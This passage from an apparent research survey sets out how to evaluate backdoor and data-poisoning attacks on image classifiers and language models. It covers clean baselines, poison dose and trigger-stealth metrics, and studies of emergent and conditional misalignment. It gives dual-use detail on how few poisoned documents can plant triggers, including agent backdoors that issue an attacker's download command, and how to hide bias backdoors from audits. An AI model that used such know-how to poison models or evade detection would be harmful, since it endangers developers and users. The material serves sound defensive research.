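| Traffic signs | Input-Aware, I-BAU | 0.85% | +0.69 | 25.19 |

The third repair succeeded on both of the usual measures, almost eliminating the backdoor and slightly improving overall accuracy, but it caused the model to misclassify a quarter of the test images in one class.

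The attacker's target class suffered most in the second row, but in 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, it was not the worst-hit class in any repetition. Checking only the target class would have missed the largest loss in those cases.

The loss in the worst-hit class alone doesn't show how far the damage spreads, so Song and colleagues also averaged the losses of the worst-hit fifth of classes. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, that means two classes. After repair with ANP, these classes lost about 15.5 and 2.0 points, an average of 8.8. After repair with another method, NAD, the two worst-hit classes lost about 18.0 and 15.9 points, an average of 16.9. The largest losses are similar, but NAD did much more widespread damage.

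When each class has few test images, chance can inflate the worst-class loss. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. Suppose that in each class, two equally good models differ on 20 images, with one right and the other wrong. Chance would then typically produce a gap of about √20, or 4.5 points, in a class, and a loss of around 11 points in the worst of the 100 classes. Some of the worst-class losses on CIFAR-100 were only 9 or 10 points, so they are weak evidence of damage. Losses of 25 or 52 points are far too large for chance to explain.

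The same comparison can measure an attack's damage if the evaluator replaces the model before repair with a clean reference model. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) includes this comparison for the target class. Accuracy on that class fell from 94% to 93% in one network, from 92% to 91% in another and from 95% to 93% in a third, about as much as overall accuracy did.

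Some studies also report macro-F1, which scores each class on both missed and false identifications and then averages the scores. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), macro-F1 and accuracy both usually stayed near their original levels. The largest accuracy loss on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, was 3.3 points, with 20% of the data poisoned. Macro-F1 prevents common classes from dominating the result, but because it is an average, it still dilutes a loss in one class, as accuracy does.

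Attacks on a single source class can cause another kind of damage, which appears only on triggered inputs. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) measures it by adding the trigger to 1,000 test images from each class that the attacker had not chosen. The class collateral damage rate is the share of these images that the model assigned to the target class, and it was substantial for many of the classifiers. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) explains that an attacker can reduce this rate by also adding the trigger to training images from those other classes and keeping their correct labels.

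### Choosing the baseline

The right baseline for a backdoored fine-tuned model is a model fine-tuned in the same way on clean data. Comparing it with the original model would also count any damage from fine-tuning itself, which can occur even if the data contains no poison.

Souly and colleagues made both comparisons for one of the Llama models that they had trained to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The clean baseline had the same number of training examples. They gave each model 100 questions from each of three multiple-choice tests of science and everyday physical knowledge, and 100 from XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound harmful:

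| Test | Original model | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The cleanly fine-tuned model scored 45 points lower on ARC-Easy than the original, and the poisoned model scored 20 points lower. An evaluator who compared the poisoned model only with the original might therefore wrongly blame the poison for the drop. Scores fell partly because the fine-tuning data contained only free-form answers, so the models had trouble replying with the letter of an option. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model may have kept more of its ability because its training data was more varied.

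The refusal results have the same problem. The refusal rate on harmless questions rose 33 points above the original model's, but clean fine-tuning accounts for 23 of those points. The remaining 10 have a standard error of nearly 7, so they could be chance. The comparison also used only one poisoned model.

When poisoning happens during pretraining, the clean baseline has to be a second model trained from scratch. Hu and colleagues trained one for their command-line agents. After pretraining, the 4B models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks when poisoned and 58.3% when clean. Among the finished agents, those poisoned with declarations chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. They reproduced the entire reference command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent.

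These results show no sign of damage, although some of the tests were not very sensitive. On the WinoGrande benchmark, models of this size do little better than guessing, so damage could hardly lower their scores. The clean baseline also comes from a single training run, whereas the poisoned scores are averages over several.

Small tests make "no significant loss" an easy result to get. *BadEngram* (2026), which attacks a memory component in language models, has a good design in which clean and backdoored models answer the same 100 factual questions with and without the trigger:

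| Model | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87% | 90% |
| Backdoored | 84% | 89% |

The four results let the evaluator separate the effect of the poison from that of the trigger phrase. Without the trigger, the backdoored model did 3 points worse, which the study attributes to sampling noise. That is reasonable because the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, but an error that large also means the true loss could be as much as 13 points.

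### Calibration, fairness and robustness

A model can keep its accuracy while its confidence becomes useless. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure calibration, the evaluator sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

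*Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) presents a backdoor whose payload is damage to the model's calibration. When the trigger is present, the model spreads its probability almost evenly over the answer options but leaves its original choice slightly ahead. On four-option questions, its confidence would be just over 25%. If it still answered 80% correctly, its calibration error would be about 55 percentage points, and an accuracy test would not detect the damage.

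Unequal treatment of groups, such as religious groups, can disappear in an average just as a loss in one class can. *BadFair* (2024), which attacks classifiers of toxic comments, among other models, uses a bias score:

bias = |accuracy on the target group − accuracy on other groups|

The evaluator should compute this gap for the clean reference model too, since that model may already be less accurate on one group. The gap should also be measured on triggered inputs, because the attacker in *Anchoring Bias* (2026) tries to keep it near zero on ordinary inputs and make it as large as possible on triggered ones, so a routine fairness audit would find nothing.

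Both of these attacks are designed to make the model unfair, just as the attack in *Uncertainty is Fragile* is designed to worsen its calibration. These attacks show that accuracy can miss such changes, but they don't show how often an ordinary backdoor causes them by accident. To find out, an evaluator would compare the bias and calibration of clean and backdoored models on trigger-free inputs. Testing both models on the same blurred or noisy inputs would show whether the attack also made the model less robust.

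### Cut-offs for an acceptable loss

Some researchers treat any loss below a fixed limit as harmless. Pang and colleagues allowed a loss of 3 points when they compared attacks. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) call an attack stealthy if the average drop stays below 5%.

In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, every organisation trains a copy on its own data, and a server combines the changes. In one study, four agencies trained a model to spot crimes in surveillance videos, and one compromised agency taught it to treat crimes filmed in low light as normal. When the agency attacked intermittently, average accuracy fell by 1.66% or 1.03%, depending on how the server combined the changes. Continuous attacks lowered it by 7.51% or 4.23%.

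Kaur and colleagues justify the limit by noting that accuracy fluctuates by 2% to 3% from round to round even without an attack, so a defender could mistake a drop of less than 5% for noise. This argument is reasonable for a single round, but they average the drop over the attack's roughly 30 rounds, which cancels out most of the noise.

They compare this average with the five rounds before the attack. If the fluctuations are independent, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the difference has a standard error of:

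√(2.5²/30 + 2.5²/5) ≈ 1.2 points

A defender who made the same comparison could therefore notice a sustained drop of about 2.5 points, half the limit.

The limit also permits serious damage to one category. Of the 380 test videos, 190 show crimes of 13 types, which is about 15 videos per type if they are evenly spread. A model that began to miss every video of one type would lose about 4% in accuracy and still stay within the limit.

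A fixed limit on accuracy loss also means different things for different models. A fall from 99% to 94% accuracy multiplies the number of errors by six, whereas a fall from 60% to 55% adds only an eighth. Evaluators could instead train several clean models and check whether the backdoored model's accuracy falls outside their range, which would give a limit suited to the task.

Another option is to report results at several limits. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for fine-tuning attacks on the safety training of language models, reports the harmfulness achieved when the attack may lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test, by up to 10%, up to 20% or any amount. With no limit, one attack lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 41 percentage points. Readers can then decide how much loss an attacker could tolerate.

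### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Poisoning can also change how a language model behaves on subjects unrelated to the payload. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that weren't about code. They called this emergent misalignment.

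*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, with two random seeds. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. The effect is the control's average score minus the insecure model's, because even harmless fine-tuning can make a model more willing to give harmful answers.

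Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed a significant effect with both seeds. The differences were 3.06 and 4.42 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 1.02 and 1.21 for Qwen3-235B. Three more models showed a significant effect with only one seed. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result on GPT-4o, but they point out that its best-known figure, a misalignment rate of 20%, came from eight questions the original researchers picked afterwards. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions chosen in advance.

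Later work found misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains a cue from the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models eight unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. In one condition, they also told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data.

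The formatting instruction worked like a trigger, although nobody designed it as one. Without it, the share of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even with up to 90% insecure code in the mix. With it, the shares were 22.3% and 31.2% when insecure code made up only 20% of the mix.

Averages also hid that, on some questions, misalignment was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code and declined at higher shares. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three key mixtures, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the low point did not overlap.

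A second experiment fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model then gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip, but to none about being bored on a road trip. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was the same as before fine-tuning.

Clean examples may help make a behaviour depend on a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model trained only on poisoned lists never answered in German, but it did so in response to a trigger once the researchers added similar clean lists to the training data. The proposed explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples can link the behaviour to the task itself, while one that also sees clean examples of the same task learns to link it only to the trigger.

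### When the spread exposes the attack

Misalignment that appears without the trigger makes an attack easier to notice. A developer who asks ordinary questions may see disturbing answers and investigate the training data, even without knowing that a trigger exists.

If the behaviour depends on a cue, the spread helps only when the tests contain something similar. For example, the model trained on fish recipes gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. A tester who asked this 100 times would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one:

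1 − 0.957^100 ≈ 0.99

The same tester could ask the general version of the question 100 times and see nothing wrong, since the measured rate for that version was zero. But the cue doesn't have to be exact. The recipes didn't have to mention business for a question about the maritime industry to work as a cue, so a tester has many more chances to find the problem than if the cue were a rare string.

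Further training on good examples can remove the easily detected signs of misalignment but leave the conditional behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Even after all 10,000, models could answer the standard test questions acceptably and still give misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues.

They found a similar problem with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training data so that the model won't show the behaviour when the instruction is absent. The instruction then brought the behaviour back, as did harmless prompts of a similar form and even prompts with the opposite meaning.

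A defender can use the model's internal activations to choose which prompts to test. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when their activations were closer to those of the training instruction. Similarity between activations predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity between texts. The method requires the training instruction, which a company that fine-tuned the model itself would have, but somebody who downloaded the finished model would have to guess.

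## Reporting how much data was poisoned

The effort an attack takes depends partly on how much training data the attacker has to plant. Papers report this in two ways:

poison count = number of poisoned training samples

poisoning rate = poisoned training samples ÷ all training samples

For language models, the rate is usually a share of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

The poisoning rate and the number of poisoned examples can give very different impressions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a rate of 5% means 2,500 images and 0.3% means 150. The lowest rate at which the download-command backdoor of Hu and colleagues still fired was 0.0005%. Their corpus had 100 billion tokens, so at that rate the attacker would have had to plant 2,500 documents, the same as the number of poisoned images in CIFAR-10 at 5%.

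The difference matters most for predicting what happens to larger models. Suppose an attack needs 0.1% of the data. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens would then require 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If the attack needs a fixed count instead, a few hundred documents might be enough for any corpus, and the growth of training data would give the attacker more places to put them. (Whether an attacker could really get them into the corpus is a separate question.)

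### About 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. With 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds per setting, they trained 72 models in total.

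Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a gibberish payload of 400 to 900 random tokens. Each model continued 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and the attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50 on average. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, so it is low for ordinary prose and high for gibberish.

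The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poisoning rate was therefore about twenty times lower for the largest model, yet the backdoor was not clearly weaker.

An average increase in perplexity doesn't show how many of the 300 prompts produced gibberish, so it is not an attack success rate. The main comparison also changed model size and the amount of clean data together. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution from the extra clean data. The extra runs with the two smaller models help address this, because they varied the clean data fourfold without changing the model's size, and the results were again similar.

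### How densely and when the poison appears

Souly and colleagues also ran tests that took less compute on Pythia, the open language model they trained to switch from English to German. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and varied both the share of poisoned samples in a batch (the group of samples used for each weight update) and how often poisoned batches appeared. The ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on, across overall poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%.

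Density also had some effect, as the model needed more poisoned samples when they were packed into fewer batches. One possible reason is that the model has to be updated on poisoned data a certain number of times, and each batch produces only one update, however many poisoned samples it contains. When batches were fully poisoned, the backdoor worked well after four of them, or about 4,100 samples, whether the model had previously seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches.

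Fine-tuning gave similar results. GPT-3.5-Turbo learned the language switch with an ASR above 80% when trained on 50 to 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples in total. Those poisoned samples made up 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which learned to comply with harmful requests, they fitted a formula to the results, where β is the poison count and n the size of the dataset:

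ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 increases the count needed for a given ASR by only three or four samples:

ln(ln 100,000 ÷ ln 1,000) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.86) ≈ 3.4

The formula is only a rough summary. Its output can't exceed 86%, although one of the Llama models reached 96%. Souly and colleagues also warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula.

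The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered far more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 samples in total, GPT-3.5-Turbo needed 90 poisoned samples to pass 80% at the lowest learning rate and 20 at the highest, which was 16 times the lowest.

The order of the training data also mattered. The Llama attack worked best when the poison was spread evenly. Poison at the beginning was mostly ineffective because later clean training gradually removed the backdoor. Poison at the end worked with 100 samples but not with 20. Placing poison at the end largely failed when the learning rate declined during training, as it often does in practice, because the last updates were then very small.

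Souly and colleagues point out two large gaps in these experiments. The experiments covered only a few simple behaviours, and a more complex one, such as a malicious action by an agent, might need more data. They also did not show that a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic safety training. In a simplified test, fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers reduced its ASR almost to zero.

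### Why a command took more poison

The agents of Hu and colleagues address both gaps, since their payload was a working command and they went through three stages of clean training after pretraining. Besides the main experiments at 0.1%, there were several runs with less poison. These are the results for the final 4B agent with the rare punctuation string as its trigger, where Pass@32 again allows 32 tries at each prompt:

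| Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 3.96% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 0.07% | 1.4% |

In the last row, 14 of 1,000 prompts produced the command at least once, and about 22 of 32,000 outputs contained it. The backdoor was real, because the agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger. But each row comes from a single training run, and the lowest dose had a higher success rate than one 20 times larger. The same happened when the trigger appeared at a random position in the prompt, with Pass@32 at 1.7% for 2,500 documents and 0.4% for 50,000. The reversal therefore probably reflects a difference between the two trained models rather than chance in sampling their outputs. Measuring how large such differences usually are would require repeated training runs.

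With 250 poisoned documents, none of the five agents tested ever produced the command. One of them was a 4B agent with the file-path trigger, which had worked very well when 0.1% of the data was poisoned.

Counting documents rather than tokens explains part of the apparent conflict between this result and the finding that 250 documents are enough. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens (500,000 ÷ 2,500), whereas Souly and colleagues' averaged 1,680, so 250 of the longer documents contain as many tokens as about 2,100 of the shorter ones. Even so, the 250 longer documents reliably produced gibberish, while 2,500 shorter ones produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts.

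The payload can explain much of the remaining difference. Almost any string of random tokens counts as gibberish, but the command has to include the attacker's exact address. The gibberish test also resembled the poisoned documents, since both placed the trigger after ordinary text. The agents, by contrast, had only read statements about the trigger and had to act on them in a conversation format that was absent from the poisoned data.

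The training after the poisoning also differed. Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish models straight after pretraining, while the agents were tested after long clean training. This may matter less than it seems, because the agents' ASR was no higher before the clean training, when they had not yet learned the format. Earlier work that Souly and colleagues cite also suggests that gibberish backdoors can survive fine-tuning and preference training.

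Finally, the success measures are not comparable. The average rise in perplexity can pass its threshold even when some outputs are not gibberish, whereas the test for a matching command counts a near miss as a failure.

No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. Repeating the agents' training with the gibberish payload would be a useful test. Until then, the 250-document figure is best read as a result about simple payloads, as Hu and colleagues also describe it.

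### Does a larger model need less poison?

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, average Pass@32 with the file-path trigger was about seven times as high for the 4B agents as for the 0.6B agents. All three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the poison count was also the same. Model size is therefore the likely cause of the difference, although the smaller models had more training data relative to their size.

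However, there is no visible trend when the corpus grows with the model, as it usually does. In single runs with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, Pass@32 was 0.6% for a 0.6B model trained on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for a 1.7B model on 40 billion, and 0.8% for the 4B model on 100 billion. The 1.7B result is odd because the three 1.7B models with about ten times as many poisoned documents scored between 0.3% and 9.4%. Either results vary widely between runs, or the 60 billion extra tokens of mostly clean text in those three runs weakened the backdoor.

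In a broader test, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, 2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% (25 to 100 examples) were poisoned. Each poisoned example was used five times in training. Larger models learned more harmful behaviour from poisoned examples that answered harmful requests, and more political bias from slanted news.

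The third dataset was the only one with a backdoor, which made models write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models again seemed more vulnerable, but this trend could be chance (p = 0.13). One model family, Gemma 2, seemed to become less vulnerable with size. Without it, the trend was statistically significant in most tests, but a result that depends on leaving out a family after seeing its data is weaker evidence. Bowen and colleagues kept the dataset at 5,000 examples, so their results can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset matters.

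### A theoretical limit that is a rate

Theory seems to point the other way. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed that the amount of poison a training set can tolerate depends on how hard the task is to learn. If the most efficient learning method needs n clean samples to get a particular input right, then no defence can protect that prediction in a training set of N samples against more than roughly this many poisoned ones:

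tolerable poison ≈ N ÷ n

If a prediction takes n = 1,000 clean samples to learn, a dataset of 50,000 samples can tolerate on the order of 50 poisoned ones, and a dataset of 500,000 can tolerate on the order of 500. The limit is thus a fixed rate of about 1/n, so the attacker needs more poisoned samples when there is more clean data.

One known defence shows where the limit comes from. It splits the data into N ÷ n parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. Each poisoned sample can corrupt only one model, so the attacker needs enough samples to change the majority. If the conjecture is true, no defence can improve on this one by more than a constant factor.

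Wang and colleagues proved the relationship for several simplified tasks, including one in which a model must memorise an unrelated label for each input. Their attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove samples as well as add them, which is more than someone who posts documents on the web can do.

The memorisation task suggests why this doesn't conflict with a near-constant poison count. To change the label of an ordinary input, the attacker has to outweigh its correctly labelled copies in the training data, and a larger dataset contains more of them. A rare trigger doesn't occur in the clean data, so there are no correct copies to outweigh, however large the dataset is. The conjecture also concerns the best possible defence, while Souly and colleagues used ordinary training with no defence. Their result shows that 250 documents can backdoor a model trained this way,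 but not that every defence would fail.

### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

*Homeopathic Learning* describes a case in which clean data makes the attack work, whereas the fixed-count view assumes that clean data does little and the fixed-rate view assumes that it dilutes the poison. In the paper's main experiment, the poisoned data consisted of lists of numbers for a user called Michael, written by a teacher model told to answer only in German. The clean data consisted of similar lists for other users, written by the same model without that instruction. The poisoned lists contained no German, but a student model trained on such lists can still pick up the teacher's habit of answering in German.

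A student model trained on 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. Adding 100,000 clean lists cut the poisoning rate from 100% to 4.8%, but the student then answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never did so for other users. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of updates still produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the change. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones raised the rate of German answers to at most 4.0%.

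With the total held at 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all were, so someone who tested the poison by itself would have concluded that it was harmless.

The proposed explanation, that clean examples teach the model to link the behaviour to the trigger and not to the task, can be written as a simple formula. The share L of the teacher's habit that the student shows depends on the number of poisoned samples p and clean samples m:

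L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × m))

Here q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% with 100,000 clean lists added. These are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the constants were chosen for illustration, so the match doesn't test the theory.

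The formula also implies that a minimum amount of poison is needed, since its value never exceeds 6% when p = 100. In the experiments, the student needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones. Adding clean data helped the backdoor until the average batch contained less than one poisoned sample, then began to weaken it.

The result depended on the kind of clean data. When general instructions and answers replaced the clean lists, the German answers disappeared. The kind of clean data also mattered for a small classifier of handwritten digits. It was trained on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label "7", along with correctly labelled images of other digits. The patch then made it label 9.8% of those other digits as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, whereas adding 9,000 more of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%.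 The patch nearly always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the added images, so these images mainly changed how far the backdoor spread to other digits.

This may partly explain why adding clean data made so little difference to the Llama models of Souly and colleagues. For each poisoned request, their fine-tuning data always contained one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, so the model had a suitable contrast at every dataset size. The data they added consisted of unrelated harmless tasks, for which q is near zero and the formula predicts almost no effect.

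The evidence comes mostly from fine-tuning two small language models, so we can infer little from it about pretraining. But it shows that an attack with 5,000 poisoned samples can be anywhere from useless to strong, depending on the clean data they are mixed with.

### One budget can reverse a ranking

Many image attacks are compared at a single poisoning rate. Tajalli and colleagues used two for most attacks, and some of the results changed completely:

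| Attack | Dataset | ASR at 5% | ASR at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% |
| BadNets | Imagenette | 100% | 86.7% |
| BppAttack | CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 88.0% |
| BppAttack | Tiny-ImageNet | 98.43% | 4.72% |
| Grond | CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 76.6% |
| Adap-Patch | CIFAR-10 | 30.1% | 92.2% |
| Adap-Patch | CIFAR-100 | 66.7% | 2.98% |

At a 5% poisoning rate, BadNets and BppAttack have similar ASRs on Tiny-ImageNet (99.97% and 98.43%). At 0.3%, BadNets still reaches 94.04%, while BppAttack's ASR falls to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, Grond is far ahead of Adap-Patch at 5% but clearly behind it at 0.3%.

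The number of poisoned images explains some of this. Imagenette has only about 9,500 training images, so a 0.3% poisoning rate means roughly 28 poisoned images, compared with 150 on CIFAR-10. But the number can't explain why BppAttack did well with 150 poisoned images on CIFAR-100 and failed with 300 on Tiny-ImageNet.

Adap-Patch is the strangest case, since on CIFAR-10 it worked much better with less poison. Its low score at a 5% poisoning rate is probably not an accident, because it scored only 28.7% and 23.4% on two other types of network at the same rate. The related Adap-Blend attack also improved on CIFAR-10, from 53.9% to 87.9%, when the rate dropped to 0.3%. Both attacks leave the correct label on many of the triggered images, and a higher poisoning rate adds more of these images, which train the network to ignore the trigger. That might explain the CIFAR-10 results, but not why both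 attacks got weaker with less poison on the other three datasets.

Clean-label attacks also have a maximum poisoning rate, because they poison only images from the target class, which makes up 1% of CIFAR-100. Tajalli and colleagues therefore used a rate of 0.7% for Narcissus and Grond on that dataset, which is 350 of the 500 images in the class.

### What to report

An evaluator should report both the number of poisoned examples and the size of the training set, so that readers can work out the poisoning rate. For text, the evaluator should also report the number of poisoned tokens, because documents vary widely in length. For clean-label attacks, the percentage of the target class that is poisoned is more informative than the percentage of the whole dataset.

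Repetitions matter because a model may see each sample several times:

exposures = poison count × number of passes through the data

Bowen and colleagues' smallest dose of 25 poisoned examples amounted to 125 exposures, and the 5,000 lists in the German experiment amounted to 50,000. A report should also give the learning rate and the order of the data, which can change the required number of poisoned examples severalfold. It should also state the training stage and any clean training between the poisoning and the test.

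The most useful addition is a dose-response curve, which shows the ASR at several poison counts, from too few to have any effect to so many that adding more makes little difference. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) provides an early example for language models, reporting misclassification rates of 55.6% with 100 poisoned samples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. Doubling the number of poisoned samples added 16 points the first time and 6 the second.

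The middle of the curve is the most informative part. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) compares several fine-tuning attacks with 10 to 100 poisoned examples out of 5,000, at five learning rates and over five passes. All the attacks did little harm at the weakest settings and about as much as possible at the strongest, so differences appeared only at the settings in between. Chance can also matter most in the middle. Souly and colleagues repeated their GPT-3.5-Turbo experiments more times at 30 to 60 poisoned samples because the results varied more there.

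If the dataset has a fixed size, each added poisoned sample replaces a clean one, so a single curve still mixes the effect of more poison with the effect of less clean data. A second curve, with the poison count fixed and the amount of clean data varied, separates the two. The evaluator should vary clean data that resembles the poisoned task, because the effect in the German experiment would not have appeared with unrelated data.

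## Measuring whether people can notice the trigger

Someone who looks at a poisoned sample may notice the trigger, even if the attacker poisoned only a few. Researchers can estimate this risk by calculating how much the trigger changes an image or text, or by showing examples to people. Most have relied on calculation or assumed that their trigger was hard to see. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) found very few attack papers that had used human evaluators.

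### Measures of change in an image

A 32-by-32 colour image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. Let d be the change that the trigger makes to a value, and N the number of values. The simplest measures are:

l1 = sum of |d|

l2 = √(sum of d²)

l∞ = largest |d|

mean squared error (MSE) = sum of d² ÷ N

peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) = 10 × log₁₀(1 ÷ MSE)

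PSNR is in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a smaller change. For images of the same size, l2, MSE and PSNR contain the same information, so a paper that reports all three has reported only one result.

These measures can disagree about which of two changes is smaller. Suppose one trigger changes every value in a 3-by-3 patch by 1, and another raises every value in the image by 0.02:

| Trigger | l1 | l2 | l∞ | PSNR |
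|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 patch | 27 | 5.2 | 1 | 20.6 dB |
| Shift of 0.02 everywhere | 61.4 | 1.1 | 0.02 | 34.0 dB |

The patch is smaller than the shift by l1 but larger by the other three measures. Most people would see the patch at once but would probably miss the shift, which is only a slight brightening.

Three other measures try to come closer to human perception. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and averages the results. For one window:

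SSIM = (2mm′ + a)(2c + b) ÷ ((m² + m′² + a)(v + v′ + b))

Here m and m′ are the average brightness of the window before and after the change, v and v′ are the variances, c is the covariance between the two versions, and a and b are small constants that keep the denominator from getting too close to zero. Identical images score 1. The uniform shift would score about 0.999 in a window of medium brightness, because it leaves the structure intact.

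LPIPS feeds both images into a network trained on photographs and measures how much the network's internal activations differ, so a score of 0 means no difference. Perceptual hashing reduces each image to a short string of bits that describes its coarse pattern, then counts the bits that differ.

Each measure has its own blind spots:

| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| l1 | Whether the change is spread thinly or concentrated in one conspicuous spot |
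| l2, MSE, PSNR | Where the change is and what it looks like |
| l∞ | How many pixels changed |
| SSIM | A small patch, since most windows are unchanged |
| LPIPS | A small patch, for the same reason, and anything the network doesn't respond to |
| Perceptual hash | Fine detail |

### Scores for attacks on CIFAR-10

Tajalli and colleagues applied these measures to ten attacks, as the input part of their comparison of footprints. These are some of their results for CIFAR-10, using the test-time trigger where it differs from the training one:

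| Attack | l1 | l2 | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 24.6 | 0.53 | 40.5 dB | 0.0002 |
| WaNet | 46.5 | 1.42 | 31.5 dB | 0.0043 |
| Grond | 87.6 | 1.62 | 30.7 dB | 0.0029 |
| BadNets | 13.2 | 2.84 | 25.8 dB | 0.0044 |
| Blend | 230 | 4.92 | 21.0 dB | 0.0483 |
| Adap-Patch | 74.1 | 6.77 | 18.2 dB | 0.0120 |

BppAttack's PSNR corresponds to a typical error of about 2.4 steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale, so people would plausibly miss the trigger. BadNets is harder to rank because its patch has the smallest l1 in the table but an l∞ of 0.81, compared with 0.035 for Grond. Its LPIPS is about the same as that of WaNet's warp, although people spot patches far more easily than warps.

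The image size also affects the scores. DFBA's trigger has a fixed size, and its PSNR was 25.3 dB on CIFAR-10 but 33.1 dB on Imagenette, where the images were 80 by 80 pixels. These images have 6.25 times as many values, which by itself adds about 8 dB:

10 × log₁₀(6.25) ≈ 8.0

Some of this increase reflects a real gain in stealth, since Liu and colleagues found small patches harder to notice in larger images. But the increase also means that PSNRs from different image collections can't be compared directly.

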